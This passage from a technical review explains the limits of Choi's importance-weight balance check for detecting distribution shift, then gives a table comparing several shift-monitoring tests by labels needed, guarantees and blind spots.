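Suppose the weights imply that 50% of patients are older, and an error of up to five points is acceptable. Even if the true share is exactly 50%, confirming that it is within this tolerance would typically take more than 1,000 patients. In the earlier example, the share of older patients rose from 20% to 50% over 1,000 patients, so the weights would be out of date before the method could confirm them. Choi's main results assume that the target distribution is stable and do not cover weights re-estimated as patients arrive.

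Choi adds a second monitor that multiplies together the weights of the incoming patients. The product tends to grow if the weighted source is closer to the target than the unweighted source in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Growth shows only that weighting is better than not weighting. The product would still tend to grow if the weights were designed for 50% older patients but the true share were 35%.

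Balance does not show that the labels are stable, because the method uses only inputs and assumes that their relation to the labels has not changed. In the earlier disease example, Choi's method would eventually confirm the weights based on the symptom, even though those weights badly understate the prevalence. The method can also miss an imbalance in any quantity the hospital did not choose.

### The tests compared

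| Test | Labels needed | Quantity tested | Guarantee | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Source and target, which may arrive late | Average loss since deployment | Limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, for independent records | Changes that cancel out; late rises after a long good period |
| Timans and colleagues | Target, after each decision | Expected loss at each moment | Limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm | Changes that cancel out; brief rises |
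| Ginsberg and colleagues | Source only | How easily new models can contradict the deployed one | Proves input shift, not harm, and only for a version that splits the batch | Concept shift with unchanged inputs |
| Amoukou and colleagues | Source only | Share of inputs with high predicted error | Limits false alarms if false flags do not become more common | Label changes the error estimator cannot see |
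| Schirmer and colleagues | Source only | Average loss of the updated models, inferred from their confidence | Limits false alarms if extra false flags do not outnumber unflagged errors | Concept shift with unchanged inputs; confident errors confined to new inputs |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Source only | Loss on source examples after training to disagree | Limits false alarms on each unshifted batch, with settings fixed in advance | Concept shift with unchanged inputs; many alarms over benign shifts |
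| Choi | None for the balance check | Gap between weighted source averages and target averages | Limits the chance of ever confirming unbalanced weights, if the weights are fixed and the target is stable | All changes in labels given inputs; imbalance in quantities not chosen |
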